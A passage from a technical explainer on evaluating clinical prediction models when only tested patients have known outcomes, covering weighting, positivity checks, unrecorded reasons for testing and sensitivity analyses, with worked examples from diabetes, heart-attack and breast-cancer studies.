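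The restriction is easier to follow if it uses a clinical characteristic. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* gives the example of a trial that enrolled only people under 85, where it would be prudent to limit the target population to the same ages. A rule based on estimated probabilities is harder to apply at the bedside and can exclude most patients. Liu and colleagues generally consider cut-offs between 0.05 and 0.2 for treatment studies. Because the New York probabilities average 0.01, even a cut-off of 0.05 would exclude at least about four-fifths of visits.

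Stabilised weights are the original weights multiplied by the overall testing rate. In the 10,000-patient example, this rate is 14%, so weights of 2 and 20 become 0.28 and 2.8. Stabilised weights average 1, which makes them easier to inspect, but the common factor cancels out of every normalised measure, so neither the estimate nor its precision changes.

Overlap weights come from comparisons of treatments, where they give the most weight to patients who had a roughly equal chance of either treatment. Applied to testing, they give each tested patient a weight of 1 − *e*, where *e* is the patient's probability of being tested. No weight can exceed 1, so the estimate is stable. But if testing is rare for everyone, every weight is close to 1 and the evaluation stays almost uncorrected. Overlap weights are therefore a poor choice for a population like the New York outpatients.

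A disease model, used alone or as part of a doubly robust estimate, can estimate the chance of disease in untested patients by extrapolating from other patients. For a group with no tested patients, the result depends entirely on the disease model. Suppose doctors tested nobody without the risk factor, and the analyst assumed that a flag from the model being evaluated implied the same chance of disease in both groups. The disease model would give flagged patients without the risk factor a 36% chance of disease, when their true chance is 11%. The estimated prevalence would be 10.0% instead of 6.0%, and the estimated sensitivity 67.6% instead of 76.7%.

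Zivich and colleagues also mention reporting a range instead of a single estimate. The range calculated earlier for accuracy was too wide to be useful because 99% of patients were untested. But if the patients doctors never test make up only 5% of the target population, and the model's accuracy is 85% in the rest, its overall accuracy must be between 80.75% and 85.75%.

### Diagnostics to look for

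A published evaluation that uses weights should let readers check four things:

- The distribution of the weights, including the median, the largest value and preferably a plot.
- The effective sample size, both overall and for the patients with the disease, on whom sensitivity depends.
- The balance of recorded variables. After weighting, tested patients should match the whole target population in age, symptoms, earlier diagnoses and so on.
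- The share of probabilities that the analyst truncated, among tested patients and among everyone, with results for several different floors.

The first two checks can miss a structural violation. If doctors tested nobody without the risk factor in the 10,000-patient example, all 1,000 tested patients would have a weight of 2, and the effective sample size would be the full 1,000. The balance check would reveal the problem, because everyone in the weighted sample would have the risk factor, compared with 20% of the target population. The weights would also add up to only 2,000, when they should add up to about 10,000, the size of the target population. A total far from that size suggests a positivity violation or a poor model of testing.

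Researchers often omit positivity checks, at least in related work. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 studies and found that 54 did not mention positivity and only 20 reported checking it.

Weights can look reasonable even when positivity is violated, as in the swallowing study from Aachen. Werner and colleagues report stabilised weights with a mean of 1.00, a standard deviation of 0.87 and a range from 0.20 to 5.45. The effective sample size is therefore about 890 for 1,559 patients, which would not worry most readers. But the researchers found a positivity violation in the decision about thickened liquid, the same decision that greatly changed the weighted average when they left it out.

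Tests with thickened liquid were not rare overall, but the protocol called for them only if the examiner thought them necessary after testing thin liquid. Patients who swallowed thin liquid safely may therefore have had almost no chance of being tested with thickened liquid, while others had a high chance. Breaking down the testing rates by thin-liquid result would show whether this happened.

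## When the reasons for testing are not in the record

An analyst can look for positivity violations, because the records show whom doctors tested. Independence is harder to check, because doctors often act on things that nobody writes down. A patient may look grey, mention a brother's heart attack on the way out, or worry an experienced doctor.

### What doctors notice and don't write down

In *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value of General Practitioners’ Gut Feelings*, Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022) asked 155 Spanish general practitioners (GPs) to fill in a short questionnaire after seeing each of 1,487 patients with a new problem. The GPs reported a sense of alarm, meaning worry about the patient even without a specific sign, in 22% of consultations and a sense of reassurance in 75%. Over the next six months, 61.7% of the patients who had alarmed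 their GP had laboratory tests, compared with 41.3% of those who had not. Within two months, 12% of the first group and 2.5% of the second had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease.

After adjustment for age, sex, symptoms associated with cancer, and the type and length of the visit, the odds of a serious diagnosis were still 5.3 times as high when the GP had a sense of alarm. The feeling therefore predicted both testing and disease, so leaving it out of the record can bias an evaluation. A full medical record might explain more of the association than those five variables did. The study may also have a verification problem, because GPs did more investigations in patients who alarmed them and so had more chances to find disease. The odds ratio fell to 3.7 after six months, perhaps because some diseases in the reassuring patients took longer to detect.

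Much of what alarms GPs could in principle be in the notes, since a systematic review, *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, found that gut feelings about cancer were uncommon in patients with no symptoms. But GPs don't record every symptom they hear about. *Agreement between patient’s description of abdominal symptoms of possible upper gastrointestinal cancer* (Hardy, Usher-Smith and colleagues, 2023) compared video recordings of 28 British consultations with the GPs' notes. In 67 of 110 instances, the notes left out what the patient had described or differed from it. GPs almost always noted "pain" but often omitted "discomfort", and they tended to leave out symptoms that patients described vaguely or with a sweep of the hand. The researchers could not judge how many of the omissions mattered clinically.

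Sometimes, however, doctors depart from recorded risk by mistake rather than because of hidden knowledge. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) used an algorithm to estimate patients' risk of a heart attack, then used later health outcomes to judge whether doctors who departed from the estimates had made mistakes or knew something more. Doctors tested some predictably low-risk patients who did not benefit, and tested too few high-risk ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found the same pattern when they compared shifts that tested at different rates. They suggest that doctors give too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain. Such mistakes do little harm to a weighted evaluation if the symptom is in the record or if the mistakes are unrelated to the disease, but accurate hidden knowledge does more.

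### Breaking the 10,000-patient example

In the 10,000-patient example, 200 of the 8,000 patients without the risk factor have the disease, and doctors test 400 of the 8,000. The example has assumed so far that 10 of those 400 have the disease, the same 2.5% as among all 8,000. Suppose instead that doctors respond to something unrecorded when they order tests, and 20 of the 400 have the disease. Doctors have then tested 10% of the sick patients in the group and 4.9% of the healthy ones.

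Nothing else changes. The model still correctly identifies half of the sick patients and 90% of the healthy ones in this group, and the analyst still gives each of the group's tested patients a weight of 20.

| Measure | True value | Tested patients | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 6.0% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| Sensitivity | 76.7% | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| Specificity | 84.9% | 69.7% | 84.8% |
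| PPV | 24.5% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

The 20 sick patients now represent 400 people, although the group has only 200 with the disease. The model does badly on such patients, so counting them twice drags sensitivity down:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{180 \times 2 + 10 \times 20}{200 \times 2 + 20 \times 20} = \frac{560}{800} = 70.0\%$$

Weighting removes more than half of the error in PPV. It overcorrects sensitivity, turning an estimate about 10 percentage points too high into one about 7 points too low. A hospital that saw the estimate drop from 86.4% to 70.0% might reasonably conclude that the model misses 30% of cases, when it misses 23%.

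None of the diagnostics described earlier would reveal the problem. The measurement-probability model is perfectly calibrated, because doctors did test 5% of the group. The weights add up to 10,000, the effective sample size is still about 610, and exactly 20% of patients have the risk factor after weighting.

Sensitivity could also be wrong in the other direction. The calculation assumes that the model catches half of the ten extra sick patients, as it does in the rest of the group. If the signs that worry doctors also make the disease easier for the model to detect, it might flag all ten, which would make the weighted sensitivity 82.5%. If it missed all ten, the result would be 57.5%.

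In the broken example, hidden reasons make a sick patient without the risk factor about twice as likely to be tested as a healthy one. The Spanish figures imply a much smaller ratio in practice. If a GP's feeling were the only reason for ordering laboratory tests, patients with a serious disease would have them about 1.2 times as often as other patients. But that figure covers any laboratory test over six months. The ratio could be much larger for a single test that doctors order when they suspect one disease.

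### Two explanations for the same data

An analyst who sees only the test results cannot tell whether the example is broken. Suppose the untested patients have no recorded model output, like the New York outpatients without an ECG. Two quite different accounts of the 8,000 patients without the risk factor then fit the data equally well:

| | Hidden reason for testing | No hidden reason |
|---|---|---|
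| Patients with the disease | 200 | 400 |
| Share of sick patients tested | 10% | 5% |
| Share of healthy patients tested | 4.9% | 5% |
| Tested patients with the disease | 20 | 20 |
| Tested patients without it | 380 | 380 |
| Untested patients | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| Model's true sensitivity, all 10,000 patients | 76.7% | 70.0% |

The analyst has only the last three counts, which are identical in both columns. If the right-hand column is true, the weighted estimate of 70.0% is exactly right. A larger dataset would only multiply every count by the same number.

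Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for every fitted model in which the chance of being tested depends on the missing result, there is another that assumes results are missing at random and fits the data exactly as well. The original model has one part that describes the observed data, namely who had a test and what the results were, and another that predicts the missing results. The counterpart keeps the first part and replaces the predictions with those that would hold if results were missing at random. This doesn't change the fit, because the data contain nothing to compare the predictions with.

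The problem remains even when the model's output is known for every patient. In the broken example, an analyst could use those outputs to impute the missing labels, but would have to learn the risk of disease from the same unrepresentative tested patients. Full imputation and the doubly robust method both give a sensitivity of 69.2%, slightly worse than the weighted estimate.

Some statisticians get further by assuming a particular mathematical form. Hu, Yu and Li (2024), in *Receiver operating characteristic curve analysis with non-ignorable missing disease status*, use one logistic regression for disease among tested patients and another for testing, which may depend on the disease itself. Together, the two equations imply that

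$$\text{odds of disease if untested} = e^{\beta} \times \text{odds of disease if tested}$$

for patients with the same recorded information. If β is zero, testing is unrelated to the disease. If it is negative, untested patients are healthier than tested patients with the same record.

The method estimates β from how testing rates vary with the recorded variables. In the logistic equations, each value of β produces a curve with a particular bend, and the method picks the value that fits best. Hu and colleagues also provide a statistical test of whether the predicted rates match the actual ones. A good match is reassuring only within this family of models, because Molenberghs and colleagues proved that some model without hidden reasons would match just as well. The analyst therefore needs some other reason to assume the logistic form, and there is seldom a medical one.

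### How a hidden sign can reverse a ranking

Schubert and colleagues describe how hidden reasons for testing can make a model rank untested patients backwards. Their argument concerns a disease with two forms, one visible on the ECG and one not. Acute coronary syndrome is an example. Some heart attacks produce a characteristic ECG pattern, whereas unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but troponin does not rise, can occur with a normal ECG.

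Suppose the invisible form is equally common at every ECG reading *x*, with probability π. In the whole population, then, an ECG provides no information about it. But doctors also respond to a clinical sign that the model lacks, such as the character of the pain. Let *a*(*x*) be the chance of testing for patients with ECG *x* who have the invisible form, and *b*(*x*) the chance for those who do not. The earlier odds formula, which comes from Bayes' rule, then applies at each ECG reading:

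$$\text{odds of invisible disease if tested} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{a(x)}{b(x)}$$

The ratio *a*/*b* changes with the ECG. Doctors test nearly everyone whose ECG looks alarming, so *a* and *b* are close and the ratio is about 1. When the ECG looks harmless, doctors test few people unless the clinical sign is present, so *b* is small and the ratio is large. Invisible disease therefore becomes concentrated among tested patients with harmless-looking ECGs. Among untested patients, the ratio is (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*), and invisible disease is rarest where the ECG looks harmless.

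A model trained on tested patients learns their risks, and so may give a harmless-looking ECG a higher risk than an alarming one. Let *u*(*x*) be the chance of invisible disease among tested patients with ECG *x*, and *v*(*x*) the chance of visible disease. The ranking of a harmless-looking ECG, *L*, and an alarming one, *H*, is reversed when

$$u(L) - u(H) > v(H) - v(L)$$

The excess of invisible disease at the low-risk end must be larger than the excess of visible disease at the high-risk end.

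The simulation by Schubert and colleagues puts numbers on this. The ECG is a single score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (alarming), and the invisible form accounts for 70% of cases. Doctors test 90% of patients who have the clinical sign. Among the rest, the chance of a test rises from 5% at a score of 0 to 90% at a score of 1. These settings imply the following risks of disease:

| | ECG score 0 | ECG score 1 |
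|---|---|---|
| All patients | 35% | 56% |
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

Among tested patients, the chance of invisible disease falls from 74% at a score of 0 to 32% at a score of 1. This drop of 42 percentage points outweighs the rise in visible disease, which is at most 30 points. A model that perfectly estimates risk among tested patients will therefore rank patients with a score of 0 highest, although they have the lowest risk in the untested population.

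The reversal requires both targeted testing and enough cases of the invisible form. With that form at 70% of cases, Schubert and colleagues gradually shifted testing from random to fully targeted. The AUROC among untested patients improved slightly at first, fell sharply once testing was about 40% of the way to fully targeted, and dropped below 0.5 at about 60%. With fully targeted testing, it dropped below 0.5 once the invisible form made up roughly 35% to 40% of cases.

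### What weighting could and could not fix

Schubert and colleagues then tried to prevent the reversal by weighting the training data to resemble untested patients. They trained each model on the tested patients in a sample of 30,000, then calculated its Brier score (lower is better) on the untested patients in another sample of 30,000. They repeated this ten times.

| Training method | AUROC in untested patients | Brier score |
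|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Weights from the ECG score alone | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Weights from the true testing probabilities | 0.638 | 0.183 |
| Visible disease only as the label, no weights | 0.638 | 0.214 |

Weights based on the ECG alone made no difference because tested patients with the same ECG all get the same weight. The weighting therefore doesn't change their average risk, which is what a flexible model learns. The true testing probabilities also depend on the clinical sign, so weights based on them give less weight to patients tested because of the sign.

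These figures concern training, not evaluation, but the simulation's settings let us calculate what an evaluation would report for the model trained without weights. Its AUROC on tested patients would be about 0.54. Weighting those patients by the ECG alone, to represent the untested patients, would raise the estimate to about 0.57. This is further from the true value for untested patients, 0.38, because the method gives more weight to harmless-looking ECGs, where the misleading pattern is strongest. Weighting by the true probabilities of testing would give the correct value and show that the model ranks untested patients worse than chance.

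Weights that omit the sign don't help in training and can give misleading results in evaluation. The error in this simulation is probably larger than is typical, because the simulated doctors follow a single sign that is closely tied to invisible disease and unrelated to anything in the record. A real record would usually contain some trace of the sign, and weights that used that trace would remove part of the error.

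### The heart-attack data

The evidence from real patients comes from emergency ECGs. Schubert and colleagues' three models did well at predicting which catheterized patients would get a stent or bypass within ten days (AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770), but did worse than chance at predicting cardiac events within 30 days in untested patients (0.381 to 0.478).

The drop looks like the simulated reversal, but the outcomes differ. Whether a patient gets a stent depends on the state of the arteries and on a doctor's decision to treat them. A missed case of acute coronary syndrome may not lead to a cardiac event within a month, and a cardiac event can have other causes. The researchers used cardiac events only because nobody had examined the untested patients' arteries.

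Frailty could also produce AUROCs below 0.5 without any hidden sign of coronary disease. Some patients with very abnormal ECGs may be too ill for catheterization, or have heart failure that a stent would not help. A model could correctly predict a low chance of a stent for these patients, and many would still die within a month. The untested group did include very sick people, since its 30-day death rate was 4.6%, not much lower than the 5.4% among catheterized patients.

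In a second experiment, Schubert and colleagues varied the disease that the models learned to detect. They trained models on ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient in the dataset had undergone angiography, and applied these models to the emergency patients. Here they could compare the same outcome, cardiac events within 30 days, in both groups.

| What the model learned to detect | AUROC, catheterized patients | AUROC, untested patients |
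|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with ST elevation (a classic ECG pattern) | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without ST elevation | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.402 | 0.310 |

The relationship between predicted risk and cardiac events reversed between visible and invisible disease. The researchers divided the untested patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk. For the blocked-artery model, the cardiac event rate rose from 2.7% in the lowest group to 30.5% in the highest. For the unstable angina model, it fell from 34.3% to 5.7%. For the model of any acute coronary syndrome, risk was high at both ends, as one would expect if the model had learned a mixture of the two patterns. Unstable angina made up 70% of the cases in its training data.

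However, the unstable angina model already ranked catheterized patients backwards, with an AUROC of 0.402, so moving from tested to untested patients was not the only cause of the reversal. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is how patients were labeled. In the Chongqing data, patients without unstable angina included those with heart attacks, so the model could learn to give lower scores to patients with signs of a heart attack. High scores would then go to people who were not having heart attacks and would therefore have fewer cardiac events.

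The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, and the hospital data are consistent with it, but they don't show how much of the reversal the mechanism caused. Comparing cardiac events in both groups for the three models trained to predict stents and bypasses would help, but the published comparison covers only the models trained in Chongqing.

### Recording more of the reasons

The most direct remedy is to record the doctor's reasons for testing, and some evidence suggests this can work. In a study of children with respiratory infections, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, a clinician's gut feeling predicted hospital admission on its own, but not after the researchers accounted for wheezing and for skin drawing in around the ribs with each breath. An analyst who has those two signs in the record might not need to know the clinician's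 gut feeling.

The measurement-probability model needs the same information for every patient, so doctors would have to record their impression of each one, whether or not they ordered the test. A box on the order form asking why the doctor wants the test would miss untested patients. The Spanish GPs recorded their impressions with an 11-item questionnaire, but for only about two working days each. A single question about how worried the doctor is might be practical for longer.

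Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note could capture more of what patients say. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026), however, 14 of 17 Toronto-area family doctors who had used such tools described notes that lacked information nobody had spoken aloud. One patient's note covered weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure but not her metastatic cancer, which she and her doctor didn't mention because they both knew about it. Patients pointed to where it hurt rather than saying where, and doctors kept their worries to themselves. One doctor told a patient only that a lump needed investigation, and added afterwards that it was large, fixed to the chest and concerning.

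That doctor did write the worry down, so a complete record is still possible with these tools. But Huang and colleagues also heard of patients who asked to stop the recording when they discussed something sensitive. The interviews took place in late 2024, and the products may have improved since, although a tool that records only sound still won't capture a gesture.

Better records can also expose a positivity problem. If doctors test nearly everyone who looks unwell and almost nobody else, recording that a patient looks unwell makes the independence assumption more plausible. But the very few tested patients who look well must then represent everyone who looks well, so the weighted estimate would be less biased but much less precise.

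### Choosing a target the inputs can reveal

Schubert and colleagues recommend training models to predict a form of disease that their inputs can reveal. In the simulation, a model trained only on visible disease ranked untested patients as well as one trained with the true testing probabilities (AUROC 0.638 for both). Its Brier score was worse (0.214 against 0.183) because its risk estimates left out invisible disease. The same reasoning applies to breast cancer. Mammograms often show early cancers of the milk ducts as specks of calcium, but can miss invasive lobular cancer, which doctors may find in other ways.

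This approach has the considerable advantage that nobody needs to know why doctors ordered tests. However, it requires labels that separate the forms of the disease, which diagnosis codes may not provide. It also changes what the evaluation measures. A model for blocked arteries could be very useful in an emergency department, but a hospital that wants to find every patient with acute coronary syndrome still needs to know how many cases the model misses, including cases of unstable angina.

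The evaluation can also be biased when the target is visible disease. In the simulation, the clinical sign marked only invisible disease. Real symptoms such as chest pain accompany both visible and invisible disease, so doctors' unrecorded reasons for testing can be related to visible disease too, even among patients with similar ECGs.

### Adding outside knowledge

If the record does not show why some patients were tested, outside information, most obviously the disease's prevalence, may limit the possible answers. In the broken example, the weighted data give a prevalence of 8.0%. An analyst who knew from a reliable survey that it was 6.0% would know that something was wrong.

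Correcting the estimate takes a further assumption, because prevalence fixes the total number of cases but not which patients have them. The analyst has to decide where to remove the 200 excess cases. If they all come from the group without the risk factor, halving the weights of its sick patients and slightly raising those of its healthy ones gives the correct sensitivity of 76.7% and PPV of 24.5%. If the analyst instead reduces the weight of every sick patient by a quarter, prevalence is also 6.0%, but sensitivity stays at 70.0% and PPV falls to 22.7%, which is now too low.

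*Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* builds prevalence into a full model of disease and testing. In the present notation, with *U* for everything relevant that the doctor can see and the record lacks, the model gives each patient a risk score

$$r = X\beta + U$$

and then sets

$$P(Y=1) = \sigma(r) \qquad P(M=1) = \sigma(\alpha r + X\delta)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A larger α means that doctors test more strictly according to risk. The coefficients δ describe everything else that affects testing, such as a screening policy or poor access to care. Because *U* appears in both equations, the model allows tested patients to be sicker than untested patients with the same record.

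Many combinations of these quantities can fit the same data, so the researchers add two constraints. One fixes the disease's overall prevalence at a known value. The other, which they call the expertise constraint, assumes that some characteristics affect testing only through their effect on disease risk. A woman's height, for example, might slightly change her risk of breast cancer, but a doctor would have no other reason to consider it when ordering a mammogram.

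The paper proves that fixing one parameter in this way cannot, on average, make the estimates of the others less precise. In 200 simulated datasets, each constraint generally narrowed the intervals and brought the estimates closer to the truth, but the expertise constraint did not make the estimate of how much *U* varies, the quantity that matters most here, more accurate. The researchers generated all these datasets from the model they were fitting, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when the model's equations are wrong.

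The researchers then applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and about 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set overall prevalence at 2%, which implies roughly 1% among the women without a mammogram.

Without the prevalence constraint, the model's estimated risk of breast cancer rose and then fell with age, which contradicts earlier research. Younger women in the study rarely had mammograms unless something suggested a high risk, and the model treated those who were tested as typical of their age. With the constraint, estimated risk rose with age.

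To check the results, the researchers looked at women who had no mammogram in the ten years but came back for a later visit. Among these women, 4.1% of those in the highest fifth of estimated risk were diagnosed with cancer during follow-up, compared with 1.6% in the lowest fifth. The AUROC was 0.63, the same as among tested women and similar to that of established risk calculators. This is better evidence than most studies of untested patients can offer. But the women who returned may differ from those who did not, and their later cancers were also found only if someone looked for them.

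As another check, the researchers left family history of breast cancer out of the data and found that it was about twice as common in the fifth of women with the highest estimated *U* as in the fifth with the lowest (15.6% against 7.5%). This is weaker evidence for the model than it first appears. The model estimates *U* partly from whether a woman had a mammogram and whether it led to a diagnosis, and women with a family history have more mammograms and more diagnoses. Some association would therefore appear even if the model described the hidden reasons for testing poorly.

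The method estimates patients' risk but does not evaluate an existing clinical model. An analyst could use its risk estimates to impute disease status for untested patients, then calculate a corrected sensitivity or AUROC that accounts for unrecorded reasons for testing. The result would depend on the assumed equations and on a prevalence figure that fits the target population. Published figures often count diagnosed cases, so they also depend on who was tested. An analyst who doubts the figure can repeat the calculation with other values as a sensitivity analysis.

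Experts' opinions are another source of outside knowledge. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with cardiac arrest patients whose treatment decisions made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It scores a model against actual outcomes for patients whose outcome is certain, and against experts' guesses for the others. The paper describes these guesses as imperfect but clinically meaningful. The same approach could supply provisional labels for untested patients, but experts who read only a patient's chart would miss the same unrecorded signs as the analyst.

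## Checking a corrected estimate

An analyst cannot prove from records alone that a hospital's doctors wrote down all their reasons for testing. But the analyst can calculate, without new data, how far a corrected estimate would move if some reasons were missing. A hospital that wants stronger evidence can test some of the patients its doctors would have left untested.

### How wrong the testing probabilities could be

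A sensitivity analysis calculates how much an estimate changes when an assumption fails by a stated amount. In *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) developed one for weighted estimates because they doubt that test results are ever strictly missing at random.

Their method compares two probabilities for each patient. One is *e*(*Z*), the probability of testing given the record. The other, *e*(*Z*, *Y*), is the true probability, which may also depend on the result itself. The analyst chooses a number Λ (lambda) of at least 1 and assumes that, for every patient,

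$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{e(Z,Y)\,/\,[1-e(Z,Y)]}{e(Z)\,/\,[1-e(Z)]} \;\le\; \Lambda$$

If Λ is 1, results are missing at random given the record. If Λ is 2, a patient's true odds of being tested may be anything from half to twice the odds estimated from the record. The limit applies to odds, not probabilities, although the two are nearly the same when testing is rare. The analyst doesn't need to specify the hidden reason or how it relates to the disease.

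Limits on the odds become limits on the weights. In a weight of *w*, 1 stands for the tested patient and *w* − 1 for similar untested patients. Only the second part can change:

$$w' = 1 + k\,(w-1), \qquad \frac{1}{\Lambda} \le k \le \Lambda$$

With a Λ of 1.5, the true weight could be anywhere from 13.7 to 29.5 when the estimate is 20, and from 1.7 to 2.5 when the estimate is 2.

The analyst then finds the permitted weights that give the lowest and highest estimates. For the lowest estimate of sensitivity, the analyst gives the smallest permitted weight to every sick patient the model flagged and the largest to every sick patient it missed. For a score with many possible values, such as a squared error, the program sorts patients by score and gives the largest weights to everyone above some cut-off and the smallest to everyone below it. The table shows this calculation for the 10,000-patient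 example.

| Λ | Range for sensitivity | Range for PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (missing at random) | 76.7% | 24.5% |
| 1.25 | 70.6–81.9% | 19.4–30.4% |
| 1.5 | 65.1–85.5% | 15.9–35.9% |
| 2 | 55.8–89.9% | 11.5–45.2% |

At a Λ of 2, the same test results fit a model that misses 10% of cases and one that misses 44%.

These ranges don't account for random error. To account for it, Zhao and colleagues draw bootstrap samples, calculate the lowest and highest estimates in each, and take the 2.5th percentile of the lowest and the 97.5th percentile of the highest. In large samples, the resulting interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time if every patient's true odds are within the chosen limits.

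The range can also contain the true value when Λ is smaller than the actual error in the odds. In the broken version of the example, sick patients without the risk factor had 2.1 times the estimated odds of being tested, and the weighted sensitivity was 70.0% instead of 76.7%. A Λ of 1.25 gives a range of 62.4% to 76.7%, which just includes the true value. The hidden reason inflated the weights of both caught and missed patients, but the range allows for errors that raise one group's weights and lower the other's, which shift the estimate more.

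The right Λ cannot be determined from data, so analysts usually report the value at which a conclusion would change and let readers judge whether an error that large is likely. Zhao and colleagues trace this approach to a 1959 paper on smoking by Jerome Cornfield and others. Some critics had suggested that a genetic predisposition caused both smoking and lung cancer. Cornfield and his colleagues calculated that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers to explain the association, which few people found believable.

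An analyst could omit a known reason for ordering the test, such as frequent urination, from the measurement-probability model and see how much the estimated odds of testing change. A hidden reason of similar strength would need a similar Λ. The model is nearly always an approximation, so Λ has to cover its errors as well as the hidden reasons.

### The New York sensitivity analysis

Jethani and colleagues adapted this method to a comparison. They asked how wrong the weights would have to be for the ECG model to lose its lead over the other tools, and measured the lead by F1:

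$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{PPV} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{PPV} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

The ECG model's lead disappeared when every visit it classified wrongly had its weight multiplied by 1.25 and every visit it classified correctly had its weight multiplied by 0.8.

The rounded figures in the preprint give a rough idea of what this does to the ECG model.

| ECG model | Original weights | Altered weights |
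|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70.5% | 60.5% |
| PPV | 13% | 8.7% |
| F1 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

With the original weights, the ADA risk test has an F1 of about 0.16. This score would also fall, because the researchers evaluated the test on the same visits, but by less than the ECG model's.

Jethani and colleagues consider such an error implausible. They tried two other large changes to the weights, leaving out the contribution of age and dropping the weights entirely, and neither altered the ECG model's performance nearly as much. The error would also have to correlate with the network's mistakes, which supports their view because doctors who ordered tests between 2013 and 2021 could not see the network's predictions.

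But the two benchmarks are weak. Leaving out age changes the weights of correctly and wrongly classified visits in much the same way, so it gives little information about an error that affects the two groups differently. Both benchmarks are also based on recorded information, and an unrecorded reason for ordering a test could be stronger than any recorded one.

A factor of 1.25 is also small compared with other possible errors in the weights. With the floor of 0.02, a visit with a 0.5% chance of testing got a weight of 50 instead of 200, a fourfold error. Lowering the floor did not significantly change the results, presumably because it affected right and wrong classifications alike. In the earlier example of patients who looked unwell, doctors tested 45% of those with diabetes and 24% of those without it, a ratio of 1.9.

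For PPV, ordinary clinical suspicion can cause this error. PPV counts only flagged patients, and the wrongly flagged ones are those without diabetes. Their weights are too small relative to those of flagged patients with diabetes whenever doctors are less likely to test a person without diabetes than a person with diabetes who has the same record. Multiplying the weights of patients without diabetes by 1.25 and those of patients with diabetes by 0.8 corrects for doctors being 1.56 times as likely to test the patients with diabetes.

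But the same suspicion would also affect the patients flagged by the ADA test. If doctors were 1.56 times as likely to test the sick patients in both flagged groups, the ECG model's PPV would fall from 13% to 8.7% and the ADA test's from 9% to about 6%, so the ECG model would still rank higher. The sensitivity analysis therefore supports the ranking of the tools fairly well, but it gives much weaker support to the PPV estimates themselves.

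The projection of 5,380 undiagnosed cases depends on the model's actual PPV, which it takes to be 14.8%. If, among flagged patients with the same record, the odds of being tested were 1.5 times as high for those with diabetes as for those without, the PPV among untested patients would be about 10.4% and the projection about 3,800. With an odds ratio of 2, the projection would be about 2,900. Both calculations assume for simplicity that all flagged patients have the same risk.

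### A bound when some reasons are recorded only for tested patients

Zhao's method requires the analyst to choose Λ. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) avoids this by assuming that the evaluation dataset contains all the reasons for selection, even though some of them are unavailable for the rest of the target population. The intended setting is a model built at one hospital for use across a whole country, where a census might give everyone's age and income but not their disabilities.

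In the present notation, let *Z*₁ be the reasons known for everyone and *Z*₂ the reasons known only for tested patients. Let *L* be the model's loss on one patient, a number that is never negative and is higher for worse predictions. The average loss in the target population is then at most

$$E\big[\,w(Z_1)\;\varphi\;L \,\big|\, M=1\big]$$

where

$$w(Z_1) = \frac{P(Z_1)}{P(Z_1 \mid M=1)} \qquad \varphi = \frac{\max_{z_2} P(X,Y \mid z_2, Z_1, M=1)}{P(X,Y \mid Z_1, M=1)}$$

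The first factor is ordinary weighting, using only the reasons known for everyone. The second replaces the missing information with the worst case. Among patients with the same *Z*₁, the distribution of inputs and labels in the target population is an average over the values of *Z*₂. The proportions in that average are unknown, but an average cannot exceed its largest component, so using the largest component for every combination of inputs and label can only raise the estimated loss. The proof also requires that selection is unrelated to *X* and *Y* given all the reasons, and that every kind of person in the target population appears in the dataset.

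Suppose that in the 10,000-patient example the hospital knows who has the risk factor only among tested patients, and that the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a correct one. Missed cases make up 2% of tested patients with the risk factor and 1.25% of those without it. False alarms make up 32% and 9.75% of the same two groups. Adding the larger figure for each type of error gives an upper bound of 34%. The bound holds, but it is more than twice the true error rate of 15.6%. If the hospital also knew that 20% of all its patients had the risk factor, it could calculate the exact rate by weighting the two groups' error rates. The bound is meant for harder cases, where there are several partly observed reasons for testing and nobody has counted how many patients have each combination.

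The analyst must still identify which variables belong in *Z*₂. Liu and colleagues assume that each variable's average and variance are available for the target population, as they often are from official statistics. Their program looks for weights that make the dataset match these figures and keeps the variables that clearly influence the weights. It identified the variables reasonably well in tests where the researchers knew which ones were correct.

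One test of the bound treated 255,612 participants in All of Us as the target population and simulated selection by factors such as income and insurance. It used log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily and is 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. The bound was at least as high as the true loss, within a small tolerance, in 97% of tasks. The next best method, which weighted only by the selection factors known for everyone, did so in 82%.

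That comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because an ordinary weighted estimate is meant to match the true loss and should often fall slightly below it. The researchers had also chosen prediction tasks in which selection made a large difference. In these tests, the weighted estimate was 0.01 too low on average and the bound was 0.06 too high. The bound is therefore better for ruling out an unexpectedly high loss, while the weighted estimate is likely to be closer to the true loss.

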